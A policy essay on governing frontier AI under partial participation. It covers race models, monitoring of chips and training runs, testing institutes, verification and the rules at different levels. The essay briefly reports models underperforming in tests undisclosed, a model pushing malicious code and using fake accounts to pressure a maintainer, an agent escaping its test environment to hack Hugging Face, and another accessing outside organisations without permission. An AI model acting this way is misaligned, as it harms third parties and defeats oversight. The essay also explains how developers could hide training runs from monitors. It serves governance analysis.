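It probably isn't purely a weakest-link problem, as some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose that ten countries emit equal amounts of greenhouse gas and nine of them halve their emissions. The total falls by 45%. Now suppose that ten AI developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that an accident at one makes an accident at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year is

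P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀) = 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3%.

If nine of the ten developers cut their own risk to 0.2% and the tenth changes nothing, the joint risk falls by about four fifths, to 1 − 0.998⁹ × 0.98, or 3.75%. When the individual risks are small and independent, the joint risk is close to their sum. If the nine only halved their risk, the joint risk would fall by 43%, almost exactly as in the emissions example.

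But the tenth developer might take the customers, staff and investors that the nine careful developers have lost, train bigger models, and drop precautions to do it faster. If its own risk rises from 2% to 15%, the joint risk goes back up to 16.5%. An increase to about 16.8% would cancel the other nine's entire reduction in joint risk.

A holdout would have to become more than eight times as dangerous to do that, which leaves a comfortable margin. The margin shrinks quickly when more developers stay out:

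| Developers that cut their risk from 2% to 0.2% | Joint risk if the holdouts don't change | Risk per holdout that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 3.75% | 16.8% |
| 7 of 10 | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 of 10 | 10.5% | 3.8% |

If half the developers stay outside a coalition, its benefit is wiped out when each of them becomes more dangerous, even if the danger from each less than doubles. A coalition of half the industry is therefore worth much less than its size suggests, unless its members can be fairly sure that outsiders will not speed up.

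All of this assumes that developers' accidents are independent, which is doubtful. Developers use similar training methods, buy similar chips and copy each other's safety techniques, so a flaw that defeats one company's precautions may defeat another's. Suppose, at the extreme, that all ten face the same hidden hazard and every developer with a 2% risk fails in the same years. The joint risk is then only 2%, but it stays at 2% even if nine developers cut their own risk to 0.2%, because the holdout still fails in each of those years. The joint risk equals the highest individual risk, which makes this a weakest-link problem. The real situation presumably lies between this case and full independence, and partial participation lowers the risk more the more the developers' accidents have separate causes.

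### A race in which precautions cost time

Competition also links the developers' risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

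A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows anybody's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε gains ε/μ in its chance of winning, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. Against that, it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. Safety stops falling when the two sides balance:

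ε × se/μ = ε/n, so s = μ/(en).

If n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them and μ is the importance of skill, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More teams and more enmity both raise the risk, and a greater role for skill lowers it.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. When everybody knows everything, the best team wins, and its safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. It can be that careful and no more, because any slower pace would tempt the runner-up to overtake it by taking bigger risks. Putting μ = 2 into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

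| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams nearly always raises the risk. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more entrants.

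In the model, two teams that can see how close they are will skimp more on safety, which is a problem for anyone who wants AI developers to report their progress. But the model doesn't include agreements, so information can only make the race worse. In practice governments also need information to check that promises are kept, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and so to reach an agreement.

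They did not work out the case that matters most for partial participation, in which one team binds itself to complete safety and the other does not, but their assumptions give an answer. With μ = 2, e = 1 and full information, the free team wins with complete safety if it is ahead, because it no longer has to hurry. If it trails by less than 1, it drops just enough precautions to overtake. If it trails by more, it can't catch up. Averaged over all possible gaps, the chance of disaster falls from 42% when neither team is bound to 17%.

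One team's restraint therefore more than halves the total risk in this model, even though the other team takes full advantage of it. But the careful team wins only one race in eight, and by its own valuation its expected result drops from 0.29 to 0.125. This is a form of the free-rider problem, and it suggests why a developer may refuse to be the first to show restraint even if everybody would be safer for it. In the model, all the remaining risk comes from races in which the holdout trails, because a holdout in the lead has no need to cut corners.

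### How close the followers are

The real holdouts do trail the leading developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest models, followed by a looser group that includes Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Between three and perhaps a dozen developers are near the frontier, depending on how far behind a developer can be and still count. The worked example's total of ten developers is about right, but real developers are far from equal.

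Finke estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by about seven months. The best models with downloadable weights are also Chinese, so open models are at least about that far behind the best American ones.

A seven-month lead roughly limits how long the leaders can pause on their own before followers catch up. One pause of 60 to 90 days, the length Dario Amodei proposed, would use up two or three of those months. If followers kept going at the same speed and nothing else changed, three such pauses would use up nearly all of the lead or exceed it. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since followers learn a good deal from the leaders' released models and would slow down somewhat if the releases slowed. A company might also train its next model during the pause, if the rules allowed it. Still, American developers acting together could take some time for testing and stay ahead, but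 not if they halted indefinitely.

The small number of leaders helps in one respect, because three companies under one government's law are much easier to coordinate than a dozen under several. If the three slowed down together, none would lose ground to the other two. The race would then be between that group and its nearest outside competitor.

### Whether fear of catastrophe would discipline a holdout

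A holdout would also suffer if things went wrong, so a bad enough prospect might keep it careful without any agreement. The economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this idea in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with a game about an unnamed danger, played by 400 students in groups of ten. Each student received €11 and could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip bought earned each member €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. The students announced non-binding pledges before buying their chips.

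Eight of ten groups reached the threshold when it was fixed at 150. In each of the two groups that failed, a single student had bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was known but the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20, ten of ten groups reached it.

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain and a spinning wheel would pick it from between 100 and 200. Sixteen of 20 groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four had at least an 80% chance of it. When only the threshold was uncertain, group members pledged about 158 chips in total but bought 77.

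A student who doesn't buy an expensive chip saves €0.95, which is its price less the €0.05 it would have earned him. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of 10 chips, one missing chip raises the chance of the loss by 10 percentage points and costs him €1.50 on average, so he buys it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the missing chip costs him only €0.75 on average, so he keeps his money. He buys the chip only if the range is narrower than 15.8 chips.

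Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested that prediction with five levels of uncertainty and found that cooperation broke down where the theory predicted. When the threshold could fall anywhere from 145 to 155, four of ten groups removed the danger entirely and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping it. When the range was 140 to 160, no group escaped. The share of students who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged fell from 98% with a known threshold to 80%, 55%, 46% and 18% as the range widened.

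An uncertain threshold was still better than none. In an experiment reported in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), groups bought an average of 49 chips when there was no threshold, 77 when it was uncertain and 151 when it was certain. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that groups did worst when they did not even know the probabilities of the possible thresholds, and that early signals of willingness to share the burden helped.

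AI is closer to that last condition than to a known red line. Nobody knows at what capability a model would escape control, or even whether such a point exists, whereas the students knew that theirs did. The proposed compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand.

A serious objection to this reading of the experiments is that the dividing line moves with the size of the loss. If players stood to lose €150 each, they should cooperate across a range ten times as wide. A catastrophe that killed millions of people, or everybody, might outweigh almost any uncertainty about where the danger starts. But this applies only to governments that believe in the catastrophe, and governments disagree about how serious the risks are. Better tests of dangerous abilities could therefore change governments' behaviour by narrowing the range. Students playing once for a few euros are also a loose guide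 to how governments act when they bargain for years.

In the game, nine students who expected nothing from the tenth could still have reached 150 by buying 17 chips each. But if one of ten AI developers builds an uncontrollable system, the other nine cannot make up for it by being extra careful with their own.

### Whether early movers could draw others in

In the race and the chip game, cooperation is a sacrifice that outsiders will exploit. Hale (2018), in *Catalytic cooperation*, argues that in some global problems a critical mass of early movers can change the costs and benefits for everyone else. The hard part is then to start action and widen it. The journal version, Hale (2020), lists three features that make this possible in climate policy. First, action brings private benefits along with the shared one. Second, actors differ in how much they want it, so some will start without waiting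 for others. Third, returns increase, meaning that each actor's effort makes the next one's cheaper or more rewarding, as German solar subsidies did for later buyers. Hale sees the Paris Agreement as an institution built to use these features.

Some safety work has all three features. A developer that protects its model weights from theft is protecting its own property, and customers prefer a model that does what they ask. Companies and governments differ in how much they care about safety, as the signatures on the Paris Declaration show. Published tests provide the increasing returns. Developers also seem to copy one another. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied its safeguards to its models' abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months, though publishing a policy takes little effort.

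Restraint in AI development has only one of the features that helped solar power spread, which is that some actors want it more than others. It brings little private benefit, and developers who carry on gain when others hold back. Most of the willing governments also have few developers to restrain, whereas Germany could create a solar market by itself.

Some political scientists think free riding was never the main obstacle, even for climate. Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in 2020 that climate politics is mostly a fight within countries between those who gain from climate policy and those who lose. They reasoned that if free riding were the problem, governments would match each other's policies and do little without a treaty, but they found that neither prediction fits the record. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) challenged this argument in *Comment*, and Aklin and Mildenberger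 (2023) defended it in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*.

The second part of Aklin and Mildenberger's test is weaker than it looks, because unilateral climate laws are compatible with free riding. In Barrett's account of additive goods, a country usually gains from providing some amount alone, but it stops too early and may do less as others do more. Their main point still deserves weight in the AI debate, where "China will overtake us" is a convenient argument for companies that would oppose regulation anyway. To the extent that the obstacle is domestic lobbying, a country can regulate its own developers without waiting for others, and partial participation will grow as domestic politics shifts.

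The comparison with climate policy may not fully hold for AI. A country that cuts emissions alone does not lose a military or scientific lead to one that doesn't, but governments openly say they fear losing such a lead in AI.

### Misuse, loss of control and races between states

For misuse, the answer depends on whether the weights are public. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will choose the most capable model he can get without working safeguards. If nine developers guard their models well and the tenth releases the weights of an equally capable one, he will use the tenth, and the other nine developers' safeguards won't stop him. Restraint is therefore a weakest-link problem. The leading developers can still give defenders time. If open models are seven months or more behind, defenders have that long to find and repair weaknesses with the stronger closed models before attackers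 get similar tools. This work is additive, since each repaired system is one fewer target, and it doesn't require the holdout's cooperation.

Partial participation should help most with the risk of losing control of AI systems. Accidents at different developers would have at least partly separate causes, so each careful developer reduces the total risk. A safety technique is also a best-shot good: if one company finds and publishes a reliable way to keep a model under control, even a holdout may adopt it, provided that it is cheap and does not make the model worse. Neither argument holds if the technique is expensive, or if a holdout close behind the leaders uses their caution to get ahead.

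For a race between states, a bargain between the United States and China matters far more than the number of participants. In *Why cooperate?*, Barrett separates mutual restraint, in which states agree on what not to do, from problems in which they pool their efforts. A bargain of mutual restraint is easiest between two parties. His 2006 chapter considers two countries that share a polluted lake and agree that each will clean up only as long as the other does. The threat to stop is believable because a country whose neighbour stops is better off stopping too. With many parties the threat is weaker, because those that retaliate against one cheat also hurt themselves and all the others.

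The United States and China could in principle make the same kind of bargain about frontier AI, with each free to resume development if the other did. This would work less well than it does for a lake, because pollution can be cleaned up later, while a state that discovers cheating after a year may never catch up. The threat to resume deters cheating only if the other side would detect it within a few months.

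## Whether separate monitors can see what matters

A bargain of mutual restraint depends on monitoring, and cheap monitoring is the first condition Dietz, Ostrom and Stern listed. Climate policy meets this condition better than most fields, so how countries count their emissions is a useful benchmark for AI.

### How countries know their emissions

Countries estimate CO2 emissions from fuel records instead of measuring the gas leaving every chimney. A statistics office uses records of production, trade and sales to work out how much coal, oil and gas the country burned, then multiplies each amount by an emission factor, the quantity of CO2 that one unit of the fuel releases. A tonne of typical power-station coal holds about 25.8 gigajoules of energy, and each gigajoule releases about 94.6 kilograms of CO2, so burning a million tonnes emits about 2.4 million tonnes of CO2. The method works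 because the carbon that goes into a furnace comes out again, and because fuel sales are recorded in invoices and tax receipts. Estimates of emissions from cattle or cleared forests are much rougher.

The national totals are comparable because countries follow the same guidelines, written by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. Members of the Paris Agreement have to use them, report every two years and let outside experts review the reports, with some leeway for the poorest countries and small islands. Cities and companies that publish their own figures mostly use the same emission factors. So the good data that decentralised climate policy relies on are partly a product of the UN climate treaties.

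National statistics can still be badly wrong. In 2015 China raised its coal figures for some earlier years by as much as 17%. Satellites provide a partial check. They can spot large methane leaks from a single gas well or landfill, but the CO2 from one power station is hard to pick out against the CO2 already in the air.

One of the best examples of outsiders detecting a treaty violation comes from the ozone treaty. Countries were supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018, American government scientists reported that the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than it should have been. Measuring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the new pollution to eastern China. The Chinese authorities then cracked down, and emissions fell. The stations could detect the emissions without anyone inspecting the factories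 because the wind carried the gas across the sea.

Climate monitoring can also tolerate mistakes better than AI monitoring can. If a global emissions total is 5% too low, governments will underestimate the problem by about 5%, but monitors who saw 95% of the world's large AI training runs might miss the only dangerous one.

### Seven things to watch

Frontier AI has no single record like the fuel bill, so a government that wanted to know how much danger developers were creating would have to monitor at least seven things.

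| What | How to see it | Who looks now | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales, customs and export records, or a registry of owners | Manufacturers and the governments that license exports | Smugglers use front companies, and records rarely show where a chip is a year after its sale |
| Data centres | Satellite images, building permits, electricity use | Independent researchers and presumably intelligence agencies | A picture of the cooling equipment doesn't reveal what the chips compute |
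| Training runs | Developers' reports, checked against their computer logs | The EU's AI Office, which relies on developers' own figures | The developer does the counting, and EU rules exempt military projects |
| Dangerous capabilities | Tests of what a model can do | Developers and government institutes | Tests miss things, and institutes often need an invitation |
| Internal use before release | Logs, staff interviews, inspections | Almost only the developers | Outsiders may not know that the model exists |
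| Safeguards | Experts try to break them | Developers, contractors and government institutes | A result holds for one version in one configuration |
| Incidents | Compulsory reports, whistleblowers, victims | Developers, victims, journalists, the AI Office | The developer often knows first and decides how much to publish |

Developers are the main source of information on most of these, and nearly the only source on internal use. This is a problem for monitoring loss of control, which could begin before a model is released. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published in November by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in Britain's legal powers to get access to models, independent verification of safety claims, controls on internal deployment, and mandatory incident reporting. Britain has one of the strongest testing bodies in the world,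 so most other countries presumably have larger gaps.

### A training run seen from outside

A large training run is the easiest of the seven to notice without the developer's help. For example, training a model with 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, requires chips that together perform about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations a second.

Nvidia's H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a reasonable assumption. The number of chips is then

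10²⁷ ÷ (7.8 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 320,000.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Its share of the server's processors, memory and networking brings that to about 1.3 kilowatts, and cooling and electrical losses bring it to about 1.4. The whole run therefore needs around 450 megawatts, nearly half the output of a large nuclear reactor.

The H100 dates from 2022, and newer chips do more work per watt. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the next generation, reach about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and need about 2 kilowatts each with everything included. If they also run at 40% of their peak, the figures look like this:

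| Operations in a 90-day run | H100 chips | Power | Blackwell chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 MW | 130,000 | 260 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW | 13,000 | 26 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 1,300 | 2.6 MW |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 MW | 130 | 0.26 MW |

A site that draws 450 megawatts needs its own substation and often its own power plant, and anyone with satellite images and planning documents can find it. A 45-megawatt site looks like many ordinary commercial data centres. The 0.45 megawatts at the bottom of the table is roughly what 370 American homes use.

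Stricter limits are therefore harder to check from a distance. The EU's rules presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and Scholefield and colleagues note that Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which Donald Trump has since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. The ban that Scher and colleagues propose begins at 10²⁴. Nobody could enforce that limit by watching power lines, so their draft treaty relies on tracking the chips themselves.

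Monitors can also learn little from electricity use about what a building's computers are doing, because the same building can train a model one month and answer customers' questions the next. Scher and colleagues expect power draw, heat and network traffic to give only some clues about this. Their draft would allow limits on how fast chips can exchange data, since training needs faster links than running a finished model for users.

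### Why the signal fades

A developer who wanted to hide the run of 10²⁷ operations could spread it over 360 days, which would take about 80,000 H100s and 113 megawatts. Alternatively, the developer could split the work among ten sites of 45 megawatts each. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. Sites that train together normally have to exchange huge amounts of data, which would reveal them, but newer methods let each site train alone for hundreds of steps before it shares its results. These methods are somewhat less efficient, and over ten sites the loss would probably be larger than a company racing its rivals would like, though a government that wanted secrecy might accept it.

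Later fine-tuning is even harder to see. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, reported in 2025 that the extra training that turned its V3 model into the reasoning model R1 took less than two weeks on 512 chips. Those chips need well under a megawatt of power. A monitor who recorded only the original training run would have missed the step that produced most of R1's new ability.

Better algorithms reduce the hardware and power use that any monitor could detect. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that pace, matching a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take an eighth as many two years from now, which would require about 40,000 H100s and 56 megawatts.

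Power and chip monitoring is still useful despite these effects. The leading companies also have better algorithms, but they have so far used the efficiency gains for bigger training runs, so their runs remain visible. Followers become harder to detect as they approach the abilities that worried people in the leaders. This matters most for abilities that are dangerous whoever has them, because monitors will find the first developer to reach one more easily than the tenth.

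### What the testing institutes can see

Monitors can tell from chips and electricity that somebody is building a large model, but they need tests to establish what it can do. Britain's AI Security Institute has the longest record of such testing by a government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. They also say that safety non-profits around the world have adopted its testing tools, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

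The institutes have a network, now called NAAIMES (2026), with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The members test models together. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes an exercise on AI agents in which the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. In July 2026 the network published a guide to good practice for independent evaluators.

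The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also dropped "safety" from its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name, "International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", and said that Britain would coordinate the network. The change suggests that the members would rather agree on how to measure a risk than on what to do about it, though it may matter little to the testers, since better measurement helps safety too.

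Adding more institutes won't remove the limits of the tests. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes in a question's wording can change a model's score considerably, and that nobody can foresee every way a model could do harm. They report Righetti's view that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. But a model that fails may still be dangerous, because models can underperform in tests without disclosing it.

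Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In July 2026, models acted against real people outside the exercise during the British institute's cybersecurity tests. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody suffered real harm, and the institute published a report and tightened its security. An experienced and well-funded tester made this mistake, so dozens of new ones would need help to avoid it.

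### Access by invitation

The British institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, but the companies cooperated for almost three years. Then, in September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left the institute out of its pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so for one of its models (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

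On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI released three more models between them. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the British until American officials had tested them. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported in October that the Trump administration had dropped the request. Britain's access to the most important models thus depended on the White House's changing position, although Britain and the United States are close allies and members of the same network.

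A partner with more resources and formal powers did little better. Anthropic announced in April that its model Mythos could outdo people at finding and exploiting security holes, and at first gave it only to selected organisations. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the company had agreed.

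The American government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, citing national security. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that some early testers, including the companies Dragos and Cisco, kept a preview version, while ENISA was cut off. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The next day the European Commission said the offer "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

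ENISA was finally testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, though Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that it did not get the newer version, 5.1. The delay was not inevitable, since The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI gave ENISA GPT-6 Astra only about a week after releasing it.

The wait lasted five months from the announcement and three from the June agreement. Five months is most of the seven-month American lead, and so most of the time defenders had to prepare. The delay came partly from haggling over the terms of access and partly from an export order by a government the Europeans could not overrule.

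The EU has since gained the power that Britain lacks. From 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission has not said whether the prospect of these powers influenced Anthropic. If it did, the case supports the polycentric argument, because one jurisdiction with a large market obtained something no treaty required. The Commission also plans to have its own secure testing platform by the end of 2026.

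### What regulators learn about incidents

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. It also opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose AI models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Some of its questions followed two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations without permission. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were,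 where they affected Europe and what the companies changed. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The office may not get everything it wants. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all. The act applies to companies that place models on the European market, so it is unclear whether it covers a model that misbehaves in a developer's test environment in California. The office also started enforcement with 36 people. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able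 to check claims about compute and test results.

The signatories of the Paris Declaration have also promised to strengthen incident reporting, and there is a plan for the United States and China to notify each other of incidents. A notification helps the recipient prepare, but it contains only what the sender has noticed and chosen to include.

### What many friendly monitors can add

Several testers are better than one if they make different mistakes. If three institutes each have a 50% chance of finding a hidden danger in a model and their methods are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If all three use the same tests on the same version, the chance stays near 50%. Common tools and joint exercises save money and make results comparable, but they also make the institutes more likely to miss the same dangers. A network that wanted the benefit of many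 centres would deliberately keep some of its methods different.

Independent testers also have to talk to each other. Schoenefeld (2023), in *Policy Evaluation in Polycentric Governance Systems*, writes that Vincent Ostrom expected decision centres to interact more or less by themselves if they had enough incentive. Other governance research suggests that they often need a push from outside, particularly in the public sector, which lacks strong market signals. The network of institutes supplies part of that push through its meetings and joint tests, but it couldn't stop one member's government from asking companies to keep their models from another member's testers. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, says the institute will use the network to advocate for American interests.

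Separate monitors can therefore do a good deal of the monitoring among friendly countries. On the scale for the six jobs, independent checking is partly done, and more legal powers like Europe's would improve it without a treaty. Knowledge of who builds what is also partly done, but closer to the bottom of that rating. Large developers that sell in Europe must report their biggest models to the AI Office, but a laboratory that keeps its model at home, or works for an army, need not tell the office anything.

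### What a rival would believe

A domestic regulator can accept a company's documents because it can fine the company for lying, and because courts, journalists and former employees may expose the lie. China's government can't punish an American laboratory in this way, and it would have to consider that the American government might be helping to deceive it. Washington would have the same doubts about a Chinese laboratory. Verification has to convince a government that expects to be cheated, so a certificate from the other side's own institute won't be enough.

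States have sometimes verified each other's promises without trusting each other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles without admitting inspectors. Each counted the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and both agreed not to interfere with the counting. Satellites could also count the largest data centres, and separate monitors would do this well because small states and private researchers can use commercial images. But a data centre has many possible uses, and satellite images don't show which one it is being put to. Checking that may require closer access, such as the inspectors the two governments posted outside each other's missile factories after agreeing in 1987 to destroy their intermediate-range missiles.

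Researchers have begun work on the AI equivalent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections of data centres, chip factories and chip stores as usable now, though they take a lot of labour and do not provide continuous monitoring. The paper cites a four-level scale of assurance for AI audits, on which the highest level would combine short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for active deception. A rival would probably want assurance close to that level, which the scale's developers regard as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

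The usual model for such inspections is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tracks declared nuclear material, visits sites, runs cameras, studies satellite images and swabs surfaces. Uranium enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can find on those swabs years later, as they did in Iran in 2003. AI has no counterpart to this test, because a chip that has finished a forbidden training run looks like any other chip.

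*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 paper, suggests deliberately creating a record of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The verifier's equipment would store a timestamped hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data change at all. The operator would later have to show that the work it had declared matches the recorded traffic. A match would give the verifier reason to think that the chips were not doing something else. The verifier would monitor one connection instead of thousands of chips, and the two sides wouldn't have to agree on a processor that both trust.

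*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes its output as raw evidence, so somebody still has to use it to check that the declared work was honest and permitted. The verifier would also need to be sure that no second cable left the building. The recordings cover only sites where the operator has let the equipment in, so they can't reveal a cluster that nobody declared. Finding undeclared clusters depends on tracking chips from the factory onwards, and China makes some of its own chips.

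The research deals mostly with whether the technical mechanisms would work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes between an agreement's rules, the institution that settles disputes and the technical mechanisms, and examines only the mechanisms. It leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, as well as consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. Those omissions are reasonable in a technical paper, but the legal and sovereignty problems are the ones that have kept the United States and China from agreeing.

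Scher and colleagues propose switching off chips whose use nobody can verify and having inspectors confirm that they stay off. This would work with today's technology, but it would be extremely expensive for the chips' owners, and no coalition of cities, companies and friendly institutes could impose it on a Chinese or American data centre.

Without needing permission, separate monitors can count large sites by satellite, collect trade records, and supply some of the tools that inspectors would carry. But only the United States and China can let inspectors into sites on their own territory, and neither is likely to do so unless the other does too. A deal between the two would be enough to secure that access, but adding more monitors on either side does not produce one.

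## Whether rules at different levels fit together

Separate monitors cannot send inspectors into a rival's data centre, so these inspections need a higher level of authority. Nesting, the eighth of Ostrom's design principles, provides a higher level to do what the one below cannot, and a way to resolve conflicts between sets of rules. For example, farmers on an irrigation canal can decide who waters on which day, but they need a river authority to stop a village upstream from taking all the water. The authority can still leave the watering schedule to the farmers.

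An AI developer can decide how to test its own model but cannot slow down a competitor. California can make rules for every developer that does business there, but it has little power over a laboratory that serves only Chinese customers. Nesting works if the levels above California handle the problems that California cannot.

### The rules in December 2026

| Arrangement | Legal force | Whom it covers | Who enforces it |
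|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Voluntary unless a law requires one | The company that writes it | Its own managers and board |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Law | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Law | Roughly the same developers | State attorney general |
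| US federal testing scheme of June 2026 | Voluntary | Developers that submit a model before release | Nobody |
| White House Accord of September 2026 | "Morally binding" | Six American companies | The companies' own auditors and boards |
| EU AI Act, with powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Law | Any company that offers such a model in the EU | The EU's AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with the act | Companies that sign | The AI Office, through the act |
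| China's AI rules | Law | Mainly services offered to the public in China | The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |
| Network of AI safety institutes | None | Ten members, without China | Nobody |
| Paris Declaration of November 2026 | Political promise | Nine governments and nine companies | Nobody |
| G7 code of conduct of 2023 (the "Hiroshima process") | Voluntary | Developers that choose to follow it | Nobody |
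| G20 Carolina Principles of September 2026 | Political promise | All G20 members, including the United States and China | Nobody |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first held in July 2026 | Discussion only | All UN members | Nobody |

The arrangements towards the bottom of the table have the widest membership but little or no legal force. Every rule backed by a fine comes from an American state, the EU or China. The closest thing to an exception is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a treaty that the United States signed under Joe Biden. But it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, does not limit frontier development or cover national security, and does not include China.

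### American states and Congress

California's SB 53 requires developers above the compute threshold to report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify and manage catastrophic risks. New York has a similar law, and Illinois passed its own, SB 315, in 2026.

Congress can replace these laws because federal law takes priority over state law. Its first serious attempt would have banned most state regulation of AI for ten years without replacing it. The Senate removed that ban from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. At the end of the year, Donald Trump issued an executive order that, according to the news site Domino Theory, sought to forbid state laws from contradicting a "minimally burdensome" national policy. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, but his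 government can sue the state or withhold federal money.

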